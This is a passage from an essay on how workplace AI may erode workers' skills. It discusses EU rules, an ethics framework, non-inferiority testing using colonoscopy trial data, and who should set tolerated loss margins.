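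Even then, many workplaces will fall outside the rules. The Act's list of sensitive uses includes pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance, but not claims for flooded kitchens, so the handler's agent is probably not high-risk. It might become high-risk if the insurer also used it to monitor and evaluate her performance, which is on the list. High-risk systems already in use when the rules start will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but developers and public authorities must make systems intended for public authorities comply by August 2030.

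A 1989 EU directive on safety and health at work already requires employers to assess risks to workers' health and to consult workers when planning new technology. The directive does not name psychosocial risks, such as excessive workload or isolation, but the European Commission interprets it as covering them. A good assessment should pick up the pressure and loneliness that a needs questionnaire measures. It is unlikely to pick up lost skill, because a claims handler who can no longer spot an inflated estimate may still be healthy.

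Under a 2002 directive, larger employers must also inform and consult staff representatives about decisions likely to substantially change how work is organised. *Recital 92* of the AI Act confirms that this duty still holds when the decision is to use AI. Consultation does not let representatives veto a decision, though in some countries they have more power. In Germany, employers generally need the works council's agreement for monitoring systems, and the council can call in an expert to help it assess AI. The marked-up text of the AI Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that member states may pass laws that are more favourable to workers whose employers use AI, and may allow collective agreements that do the same.

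*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, October 2026) names the problem most directly. It offers engineers and ethics reviewers a voluntary framework of 119 measures, eight of them under the heading "Limit Over-reliance and Deskilling". These include telling staff when to question the AI, avoiding interfaces that approve its output by default, not penalising people who reject its suggestions, and periodically reassessing how much people rely on it. An employer could use planted errors for that reassessment, but none of the eight measures involves testing what people can do without the AI.

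In one of the framework's training exercises, fictional software drafts a report for every chest X-ray it rates as normal with more than 95% confidence, and a radiologist can accept the draft with one click. The hospitals expect to handle up to 40% of reports this way. Trainees choose up to eight measures from the portfolio to improve the project. They could pick several that would slow the radiologist down, but none that would reveal whether she can still recognise a diseased lung that the software has rated as normal.

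### A pass mark for the Norwegian doctors

A deployment criterion needs a pass mark, which a non-inferiority test can provide. Before seeing the data, the employer sets the largest loss it will tolerate, called the margin. The system passes only if the study rules out a larger loss, so a larger study makes it easier for an acceptable system to pass. It would be worse to pass every system that shows no statistically significant loss, because small studies rarely find significant losses and an employer could get a system passed by testing very few people.

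The Norwegian colonoscopy trial did not use such a test, but its figures can illustrate one. Pedersen and colleagues recorded that the six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 304 of 1,075 examinations before they used AI (28.3%) and in 284 of 1,045 after it had gone (27.2%). The change is −1.1 points, and its margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(0.283 × 0.717 / 1,075 + 0.272 × 0.728 / 1,045) ≈ 0.038,

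or 3.8 points. The 95% interval for the change therefore runs from −4.9 to +2.7 points. If the hospital tolerates a loss of five points, the AI passes, just. If it tolerates three, the AI fails, because the data can't rule out a loss of four.

This calculation treats each examination as independent, although each doctor did dozens or hundreds of them. The changes in the six doctors' individual rates ranged from −7.7 to +13.4 points. If the hospital wants to know about experienced doctors in general, it should treat the doctors as the sample. Their changes average +0.5 points, but with only six doctors the interval is very wide.

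| Data | Change in points (95% interval) | Tolerated loss of 5 points | Tolerated loss of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, counting examinations | −1.1 (−4.9 to +2.7) | Pass | Fail |
| Norway, counting doctors | +0.5 (−7.1 to +8.0) | Fail | Fail |
| Poland, counting examinations | −6.0 (−10.5 to −1.6) | Fail | Fail |

Not every failure should get the same response. The Polish figures show a loss, which warrants action whatever its cause, while the Norwegian figures are uncertain and more data are needed. A rule that treated them alike would penalize hospitals for having too few doctors to produce precise figures.

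A strict margin also needs a much larger study. With about 1,060 examinations in each of the before and after periods, a harmless AI would pass a five-point margin about 72% of the time and a three-point margin only about a third of the time. For it to have an 80% chance of passing at three points, the hospital would need about 3,500 examinations in each period.

The hospital can't use statistics to choose between three points and five. For every 1,000 patients examined without AI, a five-point loss means doctors find polyps in 50 fewer patients, and a three-point loss means 30 fewer. How many are acceptable depends partly on how much the AI helps when it is on. Suppose it adds four points. If doctors work without it half the time, a loss of more than four points on unaided days means they find polyps in fewer patients overall than before the AI. If they work without it one day in five, the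 loss would have to exceed 16 points (4 × 0.8 / 0.2).

By that arithmetic, a hospital that almost never switches the AI off could tolerate almost any loss of skill, but doctors also need their own skill when the AI is on and misses something. The arithmetic also works only if there is a gain to set against the loss, and the experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it.

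### Why results should have consequences

Employers monitor sales without being required to, but they have less reason to monitor skill, because its loss appears late. *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (2026) describes a second economic model, by Bondi and Johnson, with early gains and a gradual loss of skill, as in Caosun and Aral's. If the models are right, the figures managers see in the first year are the most misleading. A deployment criterion that included skill would require someone to check for its loss before it showed up in the accounts. But agreement between two models is weaker evidence than two measurements would be.

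Much of the loss also falls on people other than the employer. The model in *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* includes workers who leave or join a firm at random. If a claims handler leaves an insurer after five years with weakened judgement, her next employer bears the loss, and so does she if it keeps her from getting a better job. The insurer that gained from her speed bears none of it. Even a well-run company has little incentive to prevent losses that fall on others, which is a standard argument for regulation.

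Staff whose autonomy or competence has eroded also make poor overseers. Faas and colleagues adopt four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues. An overseer must have the power to intervene, know enough to see when she should, be in control of herself (not exhausted, for example), and want to do the job properly. Employers can check her power with records of her discretion, her knowledge with planted errors and tests without the agent, and the other two reasonably well with questionnaires on exhaustion and engagement.

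The insurer justified its agent partly by promising that people would check its work. If using the agent makes the handlers worse at checking, the insurer loses that safeguard even though its promise remains in place. Testing the handlers is therefore much like testing a fire alarm, because the absence of fires doesn't show that the alarm works.

Waiting for better evidence is also risky. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who risk entrenching policies that don't work if they act too early and leaving society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. The Finnish accountants could still take courses and pay for advice when they had to relearn their work, but if a whole profession stops training people in a skill, there may be nobody left who can teach it.

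### Why a gate could do harm

Some skills are not worth preserving. Few people regret that clerks no longer add long columns of figures by hand, and a deployment rule that counted every lost skill as harm would have kept them doing it. Somebody therefore has to decide which skills to protect. The people who know the skills best often have jobs that depend on them, and they may want to protect more skills than customers need.

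Workers may also want the tool. Suppose most handlers would rather spend their time on the phone with customers than working out sums, and their manager refuses them the agent because their test scores might fall. The manager would be protecting their skill by limiting their autonomy. A handler's informed preference should count for a great deal if she is the only person at risk, but for less if her mistakes would harm a customer.

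Test results are also less trustworthy when a decision depends on them. A company that wants to pass could test easy skills or coach its staff the week before. Handlers who fear losing their jobs to the agent could exaggerate their distress on the questionnaire to block it, and those who like the agent could exaggerate their satisfaction, so their answers would in effect be votes. There may be a good case for letting staff vote on an AI system, but the company should then hold a separate vote and use the questionnaire only to find out how people feel.

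There is little evidence of long-term harm. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites an OECD review of studies in which people did better with AI but had no advantage, and sometimes did worse, once they lost access to it. Having no advantage afterwards doesn't mean they had lost a skill. If legislators made today's tests a legal condition of deployment, they could easily choose the wrong skills to test, and the choice would be hard to undo.

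Delaying deployment can also do harm. In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of examinations before they had the AI and in 39.5% while they used it. Pedersen and colleagues found no significant difference from the starting rate after the AI was removed. If a hospital had withheld the software from such doctors for a year for fear of dependence, it might have missed polyps in about eight more patients out of every hundred. Some of the gain may have come from practice or a different mix of patients, but waiting would probably still have led to some missed polyps.

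Small employers would struggle most if deployment depended on these measures. A firm of 50 can't measure a modest loss of skill with any precision, so it would fail a strict non-inferiority test even if its AI were harmless. It could then give up the tool or pay a consultant for a certificate that meant very little.

These objections are strong against requiring every AI system to pass such measures before deployment, but weaker where an organisation relies on human review as its main safeguard and a missed error can do permanent harm. Before letting radiologists approve AI drafts with one click, a hospital could reasonably require them to catch a set share of planted errors in a pilot. The pilot would take weeks and test the safeguard directly. For losses that develop more slowly, it makes more sense to deploy the system on condition that the organisation keeps measuring and responds in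 proportion to what it finds, because patients and customers benefit from the AI while the evidence comes in. Scores for how autonomous and competent workers feel are best reported but not used to decide deployment, since making them decisive would make them unreliable. The organisation should still act if those scores show that workers are miserable.

### Who should set the margin?

Whoever sets the margin decides how much loss other people must accept. The insurer's managers know the costs best, but they benefit immediately from the agent's speed and may have changed jobs before the loss matters. The developer wants to sell the agent. The handlers know which parts of the job require judgement, but they may care less about future trainees, who have the most to lose if nobody teaches them.

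One fair principle is that the people who bear a loss should have the main say over how much of it to accept. When an insurance claims handler misses a padded estimate, the insurer pays too much, so the company can reasonably decide how much of that loss to accept. When the handler fails to notice that the AI agent has wrongly refused a claim, the claimant goes without the money and the insurer gains, so an insurance regulator or a consumer body should set the limit. In medicine, professional bodies could do the same for patients.

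Losing skill also harms handlers' careers, and staff representatives are best placed to negotiate over this harm. They could ask for a smaller margin, or accept a larger one in return for paid practice and retraining. They should seek a separate margin for trainees, because the average across 1,500 handlers could stay within the margin even if the newest fifty learned almost nothing.

All the parties should agree on the margin, the skills and the number of test files before they see any results, as drug companies must when testing whether a new medicine is no worse than an old one. Otherwise, a company that had hoped for a margin of three points but measured a possible loss of 4.9 would be tempted to decide that five had been acceptable all along.
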